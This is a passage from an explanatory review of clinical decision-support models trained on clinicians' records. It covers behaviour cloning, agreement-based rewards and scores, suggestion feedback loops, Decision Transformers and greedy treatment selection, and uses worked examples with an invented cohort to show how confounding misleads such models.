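Practice also varies between hospitals during the same period. In March and April 2020, some hospitals in the hydroxychloroquine registry analysis gave the drug to none of their COVID-19 patients and others gave it to all of them. Differences between the hospitals' patients are unlikely to explain such a wide range. A clone trained on pooled records would average these habits, while one that also received the hospital's name could learn each hospital's habit separately.

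The registry also shows how hard it can be to tell unequal treatment from treatment that differs for medical reasons. Its figures imply that 40% of men and 35% of women received hydroxychloroquine. Patients who received it had lower oxygen levels and more often had signs of disease on lung scans, so men may have received it more often because they were sicker. Whether or not that is the reason, a clone can agree more closely with clinicians' recorded decisions by learning to treat men and women differently.

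The invented cohort can illustrate the effect of treating patients differently for no medical reason. Suppose the records include severity, and the 500 severely ill patients are split equally between groups A and B. The drug works equally well in both groups, but clinicians give it to 96% of group A and only 40% of group B. Then 102 of the 250 patients in group A die, compared with 130 of the 250 in group B.

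A clone that samples its decisions would reproduce this gap of 28 deaths. A clone that always takes the more likely action would treat everyone in group A and no one in group B, and the gap would grow to 50 deaths (100 against 150). If clinicians treated 60% of group B instead, the same clone would treat everyone in both groups and the gap would disappear. Whether this kind of clone removes the gap or widens it depends on whether clinicians treat more or less than half of group B.

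Scoring a policy by its agreement with clinicians can penalise fair treatment. If clinicians treat 40% of group B, a policy that treats no one in the group agrees with them 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a policy that treats everyone. Deleting group membership from the records may not help, because other entries, such as the clinic a patient attends, can reveal it.

### Patients who refuse treatment

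Sometimes a doctor withholds a treatment because the patient doesn't want it. If the refusal appears only in the clinical notes, a model trained without them, such as Comet, can't take it into account.

Suppose 100 elderly patients with severe pneumonia have the same coded history, and 60 of them refuse a ventilator. Their doctors respect this and ventilate the other 40. A policy that imitates these doctors by always choosing their more common action would recommend no ventilator for any such patient, including those who want one.

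If only 10 of the 100 patients refused a ventilator, the clone would recommend one for all 100. Its 90% agreement with the doctors would look excellent, but the 10 disagreements would all concern patients who had refused. In both cases, the doctors did what each patient wanted, while the clone recommended the majority's choice for every patient.

### Agreement as a training reward

Some developers go beyond behaviour cloning and use agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MediRec*, trained a language model to list the drugs a patient should take after leaving hospital. The data cover 3,190 patients of a Chinese hospital. During training, the model writes eight answers for a patient, a program scores each one, and the update makes the better answers more likely. The reward is

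R = (1.5 × F1 + 1.5 × Jaccard + format) / 4

The Jaccard score is the number of drugs on both the model's list and the doctor's, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. F1 also measures overlap but penalises mismatches less. The format term rewards answers with the required structure.

Suppose a doctor prescribed drugs A, B, C and D, and the last two interact dangerously. The table shows the reward for several alternatives, assuming a well-structured answer gets a format score of 1.

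| Model's list | What the model did | F1 | Jaccard | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Copied the doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, E | Added a drug the doctor forgot | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| A, B, C | Left out D | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| A, B, C, F | Replaced D with a safer drug | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| A, B, C, G | Replaced D with a more dangerous drug | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The reward depends only on overlap with the doctor's list, so copying a dangerous combination from that list earns the highest reward. A safer replacement earns no more than a more dangerous one.

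Li and colleagues list vitamin D among the drugs that the model may recommend too often. In their example, the model recommended it for a 68-year-old man after identifying a deficiency in his record. If his doctor did not prescribe it, the reward would count the recommendation as an error. The doctor might have had a good reason, such as supplements the man already took at home, but the reward would be the same if the doctor had no good reason.

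The model also explains its recommendations. It learned this from explanations written by a larger language model, which had to give a reason for each drug the doctor had prescribed. This teaches the smaller model to justify doctors' prescriptions, including any that were mistakes.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation*, add a safety penalty. Their model, FLAME, edits a list one drug at a time, and the reward for each edit is the resulting change in

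φ = Jaccard − α × (share of drug pairs that interact) − β × (share of drugs outside the permitted set)

In the example, one of the six drug pairs on the doctor's list interacts, so copying the list gives φ = 1 − α/6. If the safer drug F has no interactions, replacing D with F gives φ = 0.6, which is higher than copying only if α is above 2.4. Leaving out D without replacing it gives φ = 0.75 for any α. The penalty can therefore teach the model to drop a dangerous drug, but in this case leaving the patient without a substitute scores higher than providing one.

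Without the penalty, the part of Fan and colleagues' system that only imitates prescriptions produced lists with an interaction rate of 13.36%, almost the same as the doctors' 13.69%. They write that reducing interactions often lowers accuracy, by which they mean agreement with the recorded prescriptions.

*Natural Language-Assisted Multi-modal Medication Recommendation* (2025) treats a similar match as a success. Its model comes closer than the others it compares to the doctors' rate of drug interactions, and the paper concludes that the model "proficiently simulates" their prescribing. A model that avoided more of these interactions would score worse by that measure.

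Overall agreement can also hide failures on uncommon treatments. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) divides the drugs in an intensive care dataset into four groups by how often doctors prescribed them. A logistic regression had a Jaccard score of 55% for the most common group and 2% for the rarest. Its overall score was still 49%, because common drugs make up most prescriptions.

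### Agreement as a test score

Researchers also test general-purpose chatbots by their agreement with clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery consultations* rated a chatbot's advice in 81 consultations at an average of 3.67 out of 5, where 5 meant complete agreement with the surgeon. A chatbot that improved on the surgeon's plan would lose points on this scale.

*Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* compared the chatbot with a hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board in 76% of 101 cases, and an independent specialist agreed with it in about 90%. All the patients received the board's chosen treatment, so the study could not show how they would have fared under the chatbot's advice. The specialist's result does give a reference for how often experts disagree,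 and the chatbot disagreed with the board more than twice as often, a difference that needs explaining.

A tool's usefulness doesn't always come from high agreement with clinicians. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, an advice program for bloodstream infections agreed with physicians' choices in 87.8% of cases, which the study describes as "accurate alignment." Yet the program's information also led to treatment changes in 68.9% of cases, whereas a program that repeated each patient's current prescription would have led to none.

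The urgent care study allows a more direct comparison because reviewers rated both the program's and the physicians' recommendations. Zeltzer and colleagues counted a visit as agreement only if the program and the physician matched on diagnosis group, drugs and doses, types of test, and referrals. The program and physician agreed in 56.8% of visits, so scoring the program by agreement would count it as wrong in the other 43.2%. But reviewers rated the program's recommendations better than the physician's in 20.8% of all visits and worse in 11.3%.

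The program was good at spotting urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting a urine culture before treatment. If it were scored on agreement with physicians, this suggestion would count as a mistake whenever the physician skipped the culture.

### When suggestions become training data

Once clinicians see a program's suggestions, their decisions no longer provide an independent standard. Cedars-Sinai reports that Ran Shaul, K Health's chief product officer, described using doctors' daily care as an "always-on reinforcement learning mechanism" for training AI. But the clinic's physicians could scroll down to see the program's suggestions before deciding. If a physician followed a suggestion, the record would show agreement that the program had helped produce.

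A larger dataset has the same problem. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the program's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, the review treats this figure as a measure of agreement, not an unbiased measure of accuracy.

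Programs' suggestions influence clinicians to varying degrees. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first made their own diagnosis from an image and then saw the program's. When the two differed, they adopted the program's diagnosis in 395 of 499 cases (79.2%). The clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones.

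*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that when the program was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 40.4% if they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Because physicians often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, not every shared error comes from the program's influence.

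A program's influence on clinicians can set off a feedback loop in treatment. Suppose again that clinicians give the cohort's drug to 60% of mildly ill patients, whom it harms, and that a program learns to recommend it for all of them. If clinicians who would have withheld the drug accept the recommendation half the time, its use rises to 80%. Developers then retrain the program on the new records, and use rises further with each round as clinicians get used to the new practice.

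| Records | Mildly ill patients who received the drug | Agreement with the recommendation | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 60% | 60% | 7.6% |
| After one round | 80% | 80% | 8.8% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 90% | 9.4% |
| After three rounds | 95% | 95% | 9.7% |

With each round of the loop, the agreement score improves while more patients die. With the acceptance rate from the ear study, 92% of patients would be treated after one round. The loop also reduces overlap, because fewer untreated patients remain for the comparison that would show the drug does harm.

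A program that samples its suggestions could do damage that is harder to notice. Suppose it suggests the drug for a random 55% of patients in the original cohort, where severity is not recorded. If clinicians accept half of the suggestions they disagree with, they will treat 72.5% of the severely ill instead of 90%, and 37.5% of the mildly ill instead of 20%. The overall treatment rate stays at 55%, but deaths rise from 236 to about 259. The clinicians' choices also become a weaker indicator of severity, although their knowledge of severity was the reason for copying them.

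Hospitals could limit the problem by recording which suggestions each clinician saw and what they would have done without them, as the ear study did. They could also hide suggestions for a random sample of patients and retrain on those patients' records. This would still miss slower changes, since clinicians who have worked with a program for years may follow its patterns even when they can't see its suggestions.

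### The case for staying close to clinicians

A model that ignores clinicians' behaviour can do much worse than one that copies it. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) found that GPT-4, an older model, recommended over 80 drugs per patient, more than three times as many as physicians prescribed. The paper's remedy was to train a language model on hospital records. In a comparison by Fan and colleagues, the resulting model, LAMO, listed an average of 23.66 drugs per patient, close to the doctors' 23.43. LAMO learned from the records to list about as many drugs as doctors prescribed, but not necessarily which drugs would help most.

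Common treatments also have the advantage that many patients have already received them. If a treatment often causes serious harm soon after it is given, doctors have had a chance to notice and stop using it, as they eventually did with hydroxychloroquine. A new combination of drugs or an unusually high dose has no such history, and the records contain few similar cases from which to predict its effects. For this reason, many methods that optimise outcomes also penalise policies for departing too far from what clinicians do.

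Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, counted how often different sepsis treatment policies chose extreme doses of intravenous fluids or vasopressors. Clinicians gave extreme overdoses in 0.19% of decisions. Three earlier reinforcement learning policies did so in 1.01% to 2.34%, or roughly 5 to 12 times as often. The comparison somewhat favours clinicians because the definition of an extreme dose comes from expert practice.

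Wu and colleagues use imitation as a starting point for their system, SepsisAgent. Before training, its language model chose extreme doses, too high or too low, in 2.75% of decisions. Training on clinicians' recorded doses, with explanations based on treatment guidelines, reduced this to 0.51%, about the same as the clinicians' 0.54%. The rate fell to 0.22% after the next stage, which rewarded better simulated outcomes and penalised departures from the guidelines but did not reward matching the recorded doses.

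## Imitating the best clinicians or the best outcomes

A model that copies every recorded decision also copies the mistakes. To avoid this, developers can train it only on the decisions of clinicians whose patients do best, on decisions that seem to have gone well, or on the treatment of patients who recovered. Each of these methods uses outcomes, which plain behaviour cloning does not. This reintroduces confounding, because patients can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to their treatment.

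### Copying the best clinician for each kind of patient

Similar patients can fare differently depending on who treats them. Knecht and colleagues want to use these differences. Their method, deep causal behavioural policy learning, has four steps:

1. Train a general clone on the decisions of all clinicians.
2. Make a copy of the clone for each clinician, and train it further on that clinician's own decisions.
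3. Estimate which clinician would achieve the best outcome for each kind of patient.
4. For a new patient, use the copy that belongs to the clinician chosen in step 3.

For step 3, let I be everything in the record when a clinician takes over the patient, J the clinician, and Y the outcome, with higher values being better. The simplest approach is to train a model Q(j, I) that predicts the outcome if clinician j treats the patient, and to pick the clinician with the highest prediction. If Q is wrong, however, the choice may be wrong too. Knecht and colleagues therefore also describe estimators that correct Q with recorded outcomes. One of them estimates the average outcome under a rule d that assigns patients to clinicians:

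V(d) = (1/n) Σ_i [ Q(d(I_i), I_i) + (1{J_i = d(I_i)} / g(J_i | I_i)) × (Y_i − Q(J_i, I_i)) ]

Here g is the probability that a patient with this history sees this clinician, and 1{…} is 1 if the patient saw the clinician the rule would choose and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rule chooses Dr A for a patient, Q predicts an 80% chance of survival with Dr A, and one in four such patients sees Dr A. If the patient saw someone else, she contributes 0.8 to the average. If she saw Dr A, she contributes 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 if she survived and 0.8 − 4 × 0.8 = −2.4 if she died. Over many patients, these corrections to Q's prediction cancel out if Q is right. If it isn't, they remove its error as long as g is right.

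The method assumes that patients with the same record at that moment reach clinicians as if at random. Knecht and colleagues consider this plausible in many emergency departments. The assumption would fail if a nurse sent the patients who looked sickest to the most experienced doctor and nobody recorded how they looked. More of that doctor's patients would die, and the doctor would seem worse than the others. Each candidate clinician must also have treated enough patients of the kind in question.

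This is a weaker requirement than random treatment. Suppose two doctors each treat half of the invented cohort, and a rota decides who sees which patient. Dr A gives the drug to 96% of severely ill patients and 5% of mildly ill ones, while Dr B gives it to 84% and 35%. Together they treat 90% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, as in the original cohort. Of Dr A's patients, 22.55% die, compared with 24.65% of Dr B's. With enough patients, an analyst could tell from the records that Dr A is better, even though the records don't include severity.

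Copying Dr A is another matter. Knecht and colleagues argue that imitating the best clinicians would give the same expected outcomes as sending patients to them. For this they assume that clinicians affect patients only through recorded actions, which rules out such things as a surgeon's dexterity or a conversation that persuades a patient to keep taking a drug. The two doctors meet this assumption, since they differ only in whom they give the drug. Yet clones that sample their actions, trained on records without severity, do much worse than the doctors:

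| | Patients given the drug | Deaths under the doctor | Deaths under the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 50.5% | 22.55% | 28.5% |
| Dr B | 59.5% | 24.65% | 27.8% |

The clone of Dr A, the better doctor, does worse than the clone of the other doctor because it copies only how often Dr A gives the drug. Random assignment makes it possible to identify the best doctor without knowing what that doctor saw, but a model needs that information to copy the doctor.

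In their paper, Knecht and colleagues carried out only step 1, which produced the UCSF emergency department model. They point out that the method would identify the best clinicians but not which of their actions make them the best.

### Learning from clinicians with low mortality

Jason Wang, Jonathan Chen and others at Stanford tested a simpler form of this idea in 2018. They grouped hospital clinicians by whether fewer or more of their patients had died than expected, and trained programs on each group's records to suggest orders. Suggestions learned from all clinicians matched practice guidelines at least as well as those learned only from the low-mortality group.

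One likely reason is that a select group provides fewer patients to learn from. Some of its members may also have been selected by luck. If 100 equally good clinicians each treat 50 patients with a 10% risk of death, each should lose five on average, but about 11 will lose two or fewer. A program that copied only those 11 would discard most of its data without learning from better clinicians.

### Smart Imitator: sorting good decisions from bad

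Good clinicians sometimes make bad decisions, and patients sometimes survive bad treatment. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore judge each decision separately. They criticise an earlier method that labelled every action good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. That method could label the same treatment good for one patient and bad for a similar one.

Their own rules look at the patient's next recorded state, which is four hours later for sepsis and at the next visit for diabetes. The basic sepsis rule marks a decision as poor if all of the following are true afterwards:

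- The SOFA score, which measures organ failure, has risen.
- Lactate has risen and is at least 4.
- Mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 mmHg.

Very sick patients often get worse whatever their doctors do, so Perera and colleagues also tried a comparative rule. It gives a patient one point for a higher SOFA score, one for lactate that has risen above 2, and one for blood pressure that has fallen below 65. A decision counts as poor if the patient's points exceed the average for patients who were in a similar condition beforehand. For diabetes, a decision is poor if both fasting blood sugar and HbA1c have risen.

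The comparative rule is fairer to doctors with very sick patients, but it still rates a decision by its result. Suppose ten similar patients all receive the same dose, and four get one point while six get none. The average is 0.4, so the rule marks four of the ten decisions as poor, even though all ten were identical.

Perera and colleagues then train three policies. A "nonoptimal" policy clones the poor decisions. An "optimal" policy learns from the remaining decisions, with two other networks pushing its actions toward those decisions and away from the poor ones. A "suboptimal" policy learns from an equal mixture of the other two policies' actions.

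Next, the program applies the three policies to another set of patients and trains a reward function to score their actions. The optimal policy should get the highest total and the nonoptimal policy the lowest. For each pair of treatment courses, the main part of the loss is

−log σ(C_better − C_worse), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{−x})

where C is the total reward of a course. If the better course leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Finally, reinforcement learning finds a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible. That policy can depart from what the clinicians did.

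The program replaces the recorded actions with a policy's actions but leaves the patients' recorded states unchanged. The reward function therefore learns to distinguish the three policies without learning how patients would have responded to them. If the labels the policies are based on are wrong, the reward will be wrong too.

Perera and colleagues tested the method on 12,305 intensive care patients with sepsis and 1,601 patients with type 2 diabetes at a Singapore hospital. The sepsis result below is for the comparative rule.

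| Estimated result | Clinicians | Best earlier method | Smart Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: patients who die | 21.4% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Diabetes: patients with HbA1c of 7% or more | 73.6% | 66.4% | 58.2% |

Nobody treated patients according to these policies, so the figures are off-policy estimates from old records. The estimates for sepsis had an effective sample size of 860 treatment steps, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians. The estimated death rate is especially indirect because Perera and colleagues derived it from the relationship between estimated reward and deaths in the records.

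Perera and colleagues write that the method reduces confounding even when the records don't capture every confounder. But the procedure cannot recover a reason for treatment that nobody recorded. If doctors give more vasopressors to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the rules will tend to mark those doses as poor. The policies still recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave, so this bias did not dominate the results. Perera and colleagues cite clinical trials in support of higher vasopressor use.

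### Choosing among the most common treatments

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* makes a smaller change to the cloned policy. It uses decision trees to sort patients into groups that clinicians treated similarly. The simplest policy gives each patient the most common treatment in their group. A looser version allows the k most common treatments and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If clinicians chose four treatments in 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of a group's cases, the policy with k = 2 would choose the first two with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%.

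These policies follow the majority without considering outcomes. An outcome-guided version considers the k most common treatments and picks the one whose recipients in the group had the best average outcome. In the invented cohort with severity recorded, a tree would separate the severe patients from the mild ones. With k = 2, the outcome-guided policy would treat only the severe patients, which is the best rule.

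If the records omitted severity, all 1,000 patients would be in one group. The outcome-guided policy would withhold the drug from everyone, because a smaller share of untreated patients than treated patients died. The policy would appear to have a death rate of 10.2%, but 32% of patients would die. According to the paper, unrecorded confounders can make the outcome-guided policy look better than it is.

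The paper tested its policies on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis, repeating the whole procedure 50 times with different splits of the data. The arthritis score in the table is 10 minus a measure of disease activity, so higher is better. For sepsis, the paper scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and the table shows these scores converted to death rates. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients whose records an estimate is based on.

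| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample size | Sepsis deaths | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 14% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 13% | 64 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 7% | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method | 0.0 | 5 | 5% | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 1% | 2 |

According to these estimates, doctors could cut sepsis deaths from 14% to 1% by choosing doses at random. This absurd result comes from an effective sample size of about two patients. The outcome-guided policy's good results have effective sample sizes of 17 and 7 patients, so they are only slightly more trustworthy.

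The result for the most common treatment in arthritis is much better supported. It suggests that standardising treatment would lower disease activity by about 1.8 points on average. For sepsis, the apparent gain is small compared with the uncertainty, since the middle half of the 50 estimated death rates ranged from about 9% to 17%.

Matsson argues that standardising common treatments may also reduce unwarranted differences between clinicians. But unless k is large, the policy cannot recommend a treatment that few clinicians use.

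### Decision Transformers: entering the desired outcome

A Decision Transformer learns from good and bad results alike and lets the user choose between them afterwards. Its training data include, at each decision, the total reward the patient went on to receive, called the return-to-go and written R_t. The model learns to predict the clinician's action from that future result and the history:

p(a_t | h_t, R_t)

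R_t is unknown for a new patient, so the user enters the result they want, such as survival. The model then predicts what clinicians did for similar patients who survived. This is behaviour cloning with one extra input, and it requires no separate estimate of each treatment's effect. MeDT, an early medical example, recommended drug doses for sepsis. Its users could ask for both survival and a particular short-term improvement in the patient's severity score.

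In *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery*, Mao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a Decision Transformer to suggest fluids, vasopressors and changes in the depth of anaesthesia. One aim is to prevent low blood pressure during an operation, which they measure by how far the pressure falls below a threshold and for how long. With a threshold of 65 mmHg, ten minutes at 55 mmHg count as 100 mmHg-minutes.

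Their training loss adds a penalty for departing from clinicians' behaviour:

L = L_DT + λ × E[D_KL(π ‖ π_clinicians)]

L_DT measures how badly the model predicts the recorded actions. D_KL is zero when the model's action probabilities equal the clinicians' and grows as they diverge, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The program removes any action that exceeds the dose limits in clinical guidelines and can withhold a recommendation when its predictions are too uncertain.

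In an off-policy evaluation, the model's estimated return was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the clinicians and 0.66 for a plain clone. About 74% of its recommendations were close to what the clinician had done. None broke the dose limits, which the program makes impossible to break. Asking the model for less hypotension reduced the estimated amount of it, up to a point.

This method suits operating rooms better than most of medicine because monitors record blood pressure continuously and drugs change it within minutes. But an anaesthetist may give a vasopressor because the surgeon has just warned of heavy bleeding. If the pressure still drops and the warning isn't in the data, the model will associate the vasopressor with a bad result.

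### Why asking for survival can cost lives

Bayes' rule shows how entering an outcome y changes the clone:

p(a | h, y) = p(a | h) × p(y | h, a) / p(y | h)

The model multiplies the clinicians' usual probability of an action by how often patients who received it had the outcome, relative to the average. But this outcome rate, p(y | h, a), comes from patients whose clinicians chose the action, so it is subject to confounding by indication.

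In the invented cohort without severity, 360 of the 550 treated patients and 404 of the 450 untreated patients survived, so 47.1% of the 764 survivors had received the drug. If the user asks for survival, a model that samples its actions gives the drug to 47.1% of patients instead of 55%. Deaths rise from 28.15% to 28.7% (0.471 × 25% + 0.529 × 32%). If the model always takes the more likely action, it withholds the drug from everyone and 32% die.

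The drug saves lives on average, but survival is also a sign of mild illness. Mildly ill patients made up half of all patients but 62% of survivors, and clinicians seldom gave them the drug. When a user asks for survival, the model therefore acts as if the patient were probably less ill. The user's request provides false evidence about the patient, as the model's own action does in self-delusion.

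Asking for death shows how misleading this is. Of the 236 patients who died, 190 had received the drug, or 80.5%.

| Outcome the user enters | How the model chooses | Patients given the drug | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain clone) | Sampling | 55% | 28.15% |
| Survival | Sampling | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Survival | Likelier action | 0% | 32% |
| Death | Sampling | 80.5% | 26.4% |
| Death | Likelier action | 100% | 25% |

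In this cohort, more patients would survive if the user asked the model for death.

### When asking for a good outcome works

If the history includes every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome, conditioning on a good outcome shifts a single decision toward the better treatment. Suppose the cohort's records include severity. Conditioning on survival then raises the drug rate among severely ill patients from 90% to 93.1% and lowers it among mildly ill ones from 20% to 19%. Deaths fall from 23.6% to 23.3%, but the best rule would reduce them to 22%.

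The gain is small because many patients survive without the better treatment, so survival is only weak evidence that the treatment was right. Suppose 90% of patients survive with treatment A and 60% with treatment B, and doctors give A to a random 10% of patients. Among the survivors, only 14.3% received A. A model trained on these survivors that always chose the more likely treatment would still give everyone B.

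Asking a model for the best result on record can be worse, because this favors risky treatments. For example, one treatment might always leave patients with a quality of life of 60 out of 100, while another leaves one patient in ten at 100 and the rest at 0. Everyone who scored 100 received the second treatment, so a model asked for 100 would always choose it, although that treatment's average result is only 10.

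Neither problem arises if the history and the action fully determine the result, as in many computer games. An action that led to success in the records will then lead to success again after the same history. Even then, the model needs examples of the desired result from similar starting points. Medical outcomes are rarely this certain, though short-term targets, such as blood pressure in the next few minutes, are more predictable than survival.

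Treatment that involves several decisions adds another difficulty, because the outcome after an early decision also depends on later ones. Suppose an operation stabilises patients, but every patient who had it then received the wrong drug and died. Other patients became just as stable without the operation, received the right drug and survived. Combining the operation with the right drug might work well, but a model that imitates the treatment of survivors would avoid the operation because no recorded patient survived after it.

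## Greedy treatment selection: choosing the best predicted next result

Greedy selection compares the available treatments by their predicted next result and picks the best one. If Q̂(h, a) is a model's estimate of that result for a patient with history h who receives treatment a, the greedy policy is

π(h) = argmax_a Q̂(h, a)

where argmax means the treatment with the highest estimate. The result could be survival to discharge, blood pressure in six hours, or whether an antibiotic kills the bacteria. Any patient dynamics model that takes the treatment as an input can supply the estimates. Unlike a clone, a greedy policy may recommend treatments that clinicians seldom choose.

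The policy can fail because its predictions are confounded, because the highest estimate is often too high by chance, or because the treatment with the best next result leads to a worse outcome later.

### Confounded predictions

In the invented cohort, most untreated patients were only mildly ill, so they survived more often than the treated ones. If the records omit severity, a greedy policy would therefore withhold the drug from everyone, and 32% of patients would die. This is the worst policy possible with those records, since treating even a few patients at random would lower the expected death rate. With severity recorded, a greedy policy treats only the severely ill, which is the best policy for this cohort.

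### Lucky estimates

Suppose the records contain 24 doses of a drug, each given to 20 patients, and the true survival rate is 80% for every dose. By chance, some doses will have 14 survivors and others 18 or 19. The dose with the most survivors will have about 19 on average, or 95%. A greedy policy would pick that dose and predict 95% survival, but only 80% of new patients would survive.

The choice does no harm here because all the doses are equally good. But suppose 2,000 other patients received a standard dose with a true survival rate of 85%, so its estimate is close to 85%. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one of the 24 rare doses has 18 or more survivors, a rate of at least 90%. The greedy policy would therefore almost always choose a worse dose over the standard one, and five more patients in every 100 would die.

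This kind of luck most inflates the estimates for rarely used treatments, because estimates from small groups vary the most. The table shows how three common corrections would handle the standard dose and a rare dose given to 20 patients, 19 of whom survived.

| Basis for the choice | Standard dose | Rare dose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded survival | 85% | 95% |
| Survival after shrinkage | 84.8% | 82.5% |
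| Lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 83% | 75% |
| Minimum of 100 patients | Allowed | Excluded |

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of all the treatments, most strongly for small groups. The figures in the table come from adding 100 imaginary patients with 80% survival to each group. A lower confidence bound replaces each estimate with a pessimistic one, which is lower when the group has fewer patients. A minimum count removes rare treatments from the comparison.

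All three remedies favour what clinicians already do often, so they would also pass over a rare treatment that is better. Larger groups don't remove the problem entirely. With 200 patients per dose, the best-looking of the 24 equally effective doses would still show about 85% survival. Developers can correct an exaggerated prediction by using half of the patients to choose the treatment and the other half to estimate its results, but the chosen treatment may still be wrong.

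### Better now, worse later

A greedy policy can also choose badly when its predictions are correct. Suppose doctors can start with a broad antibiotic, which acts against many kinds of bacteria, or a narrow one. If the first course fails, they prescribe a different drug. Infections that survive the broad antibiotic resist most alternatives, while those that survive the narrow one usually respond to the second drug.

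| First antibiotic | Cured by the first course | Cured by the second course | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 10% of the remaining 10% | 91% |
| Narrow | 80% | 90% of the remaining 20% | 98% |

The greedy policy picks the broad drug because 90% is more than 80%. This choice leaves seven more patients in every 100 ill after both courses than picking the other drug would.

Something similar happens with real antibiotics. Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, studied 140,349 treated urinary tract infections in Israel. Even when a laboratory test showed that the prescribed drug worked against the bacteria, 9.2% of infections came back within four weeks, many of them resistant to the drug the patient had just taken. The researchers sequenced bacteria from before and after treatment and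 found that the original strain had rarely evolved resistance. In 93% of the *E. coli* infections that gained resistance, a different strain had taken over.

That makes the risk partly predictable, because resistant strains often appear in a patient's earlier infections. Stracy and colleagues trained a model for each antibiotic to predict the risk of a resistant recurrence, then picked the drug with the lowest risk among those that worked against the current infection. The estimated risk was 70% lower than with the doctors' choices. It was 48% lower when they had to use each drug as often as the doctors did and could change only which patients received it. These figures are predictions, since nobody observed what the alternative drugs would have done.

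This policy is still greedy, but it is based on a result a few weeks later. Looking further ahead helps up to a point, because the longer the wait for the outcome, the more it depends on treatments given after the one being compared.

### Stand-in outcomes

Developers often replace the outcome that matters with one they can measure sooner. Blood pressure, for example, responds to a drug within weeks and appears in most records, while a stroke may come years later or never. A policy that picks the drug predicted to lower blood pressure most will ignore any harm that blood pressure does not reflect.

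In an opinion piece for STAT (2024), the physician Saurabh Gombar describes a patient whose blood pressure remains high after six months on a low dose of losartan. A program finds 10,000 similar patients and compares half a dozen treatments by blood pressure and heart attack risk. Hydrochlorothiazide looks best on both, so the doctor adds it. A year later the patient has gout, a painful joint disease that this type of drug makes more likely.

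The doctor may still have chosen well. The risk of heart attack was a few percentage points lower with hydrochlorothiazide, and if the drug caused that difference, it could outweigh some additional gout. But the doctor couldn't weigh the two risks because the program left gout out of the comparison. Gombar also objects that such programs give no confidence intervals and may mix patients at different stages of treatment. He works for Atropos Health, a company that produces evidence from health records, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals obtain such evidence.

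### Best Care Choices for My Patient

Epic sells the kind of feature Gombar warns about, called Best Care Choices for My Patient. It finds similar patients in the Cosmos database and shows the clinician how they responded to each treatment under consideration. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would start with high blood pressure. By August 2026 the feature was live at nearly 60 organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

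The feature is not itself a greedy policy, because the clinician still decides, but a clinician who simply picks the option with the best figures is following one. Epic's descriptions encourage this. Epic's overview (2023) describes the feature as showing "what's worked best for similar patients." In WisBusiness' *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer*, Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, describes finding what led to the fewest strokes or heart attacks among similar patients, "and maybe we'll pick that medication instead."

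"Worked best" is a causal claim, and it holds only if the comparison accounts for why similar patients received different drugs. Epic's *Cosmos* website does not explain how the feature adjusts for those reasons and reports no evaluation of it. Searches found no published method or evaluation.

With more than 300 million patients in the database, chance errors should be small for common drugs, even among patients who match closely. These errors grow as the definition of "similar" becomes narrower, because fewer patients remain for each option. However large the database is, patients can't be matched on something nobody recorded, such as severity in the invented cohort.

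Others have published adjustment methods for the same decision. *Personalized Predictions and Prescriptions for Hypertension*, a study of health records, uses propensity scores and matching to make patients on different blood pressure drugs more comparable. Several models then predict the patient's outcome under each drug and vote on which to recommend. The adjustment covers only recorded differences between patients, but doctors can see which ones.

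### When the next result is enough

Greedy selection works well for a single decision, or for one that doesn't change the patient's later options. The records must also contain the reasons for treatment, and the outcome must appear soon enough that other treatments have little influence on it.

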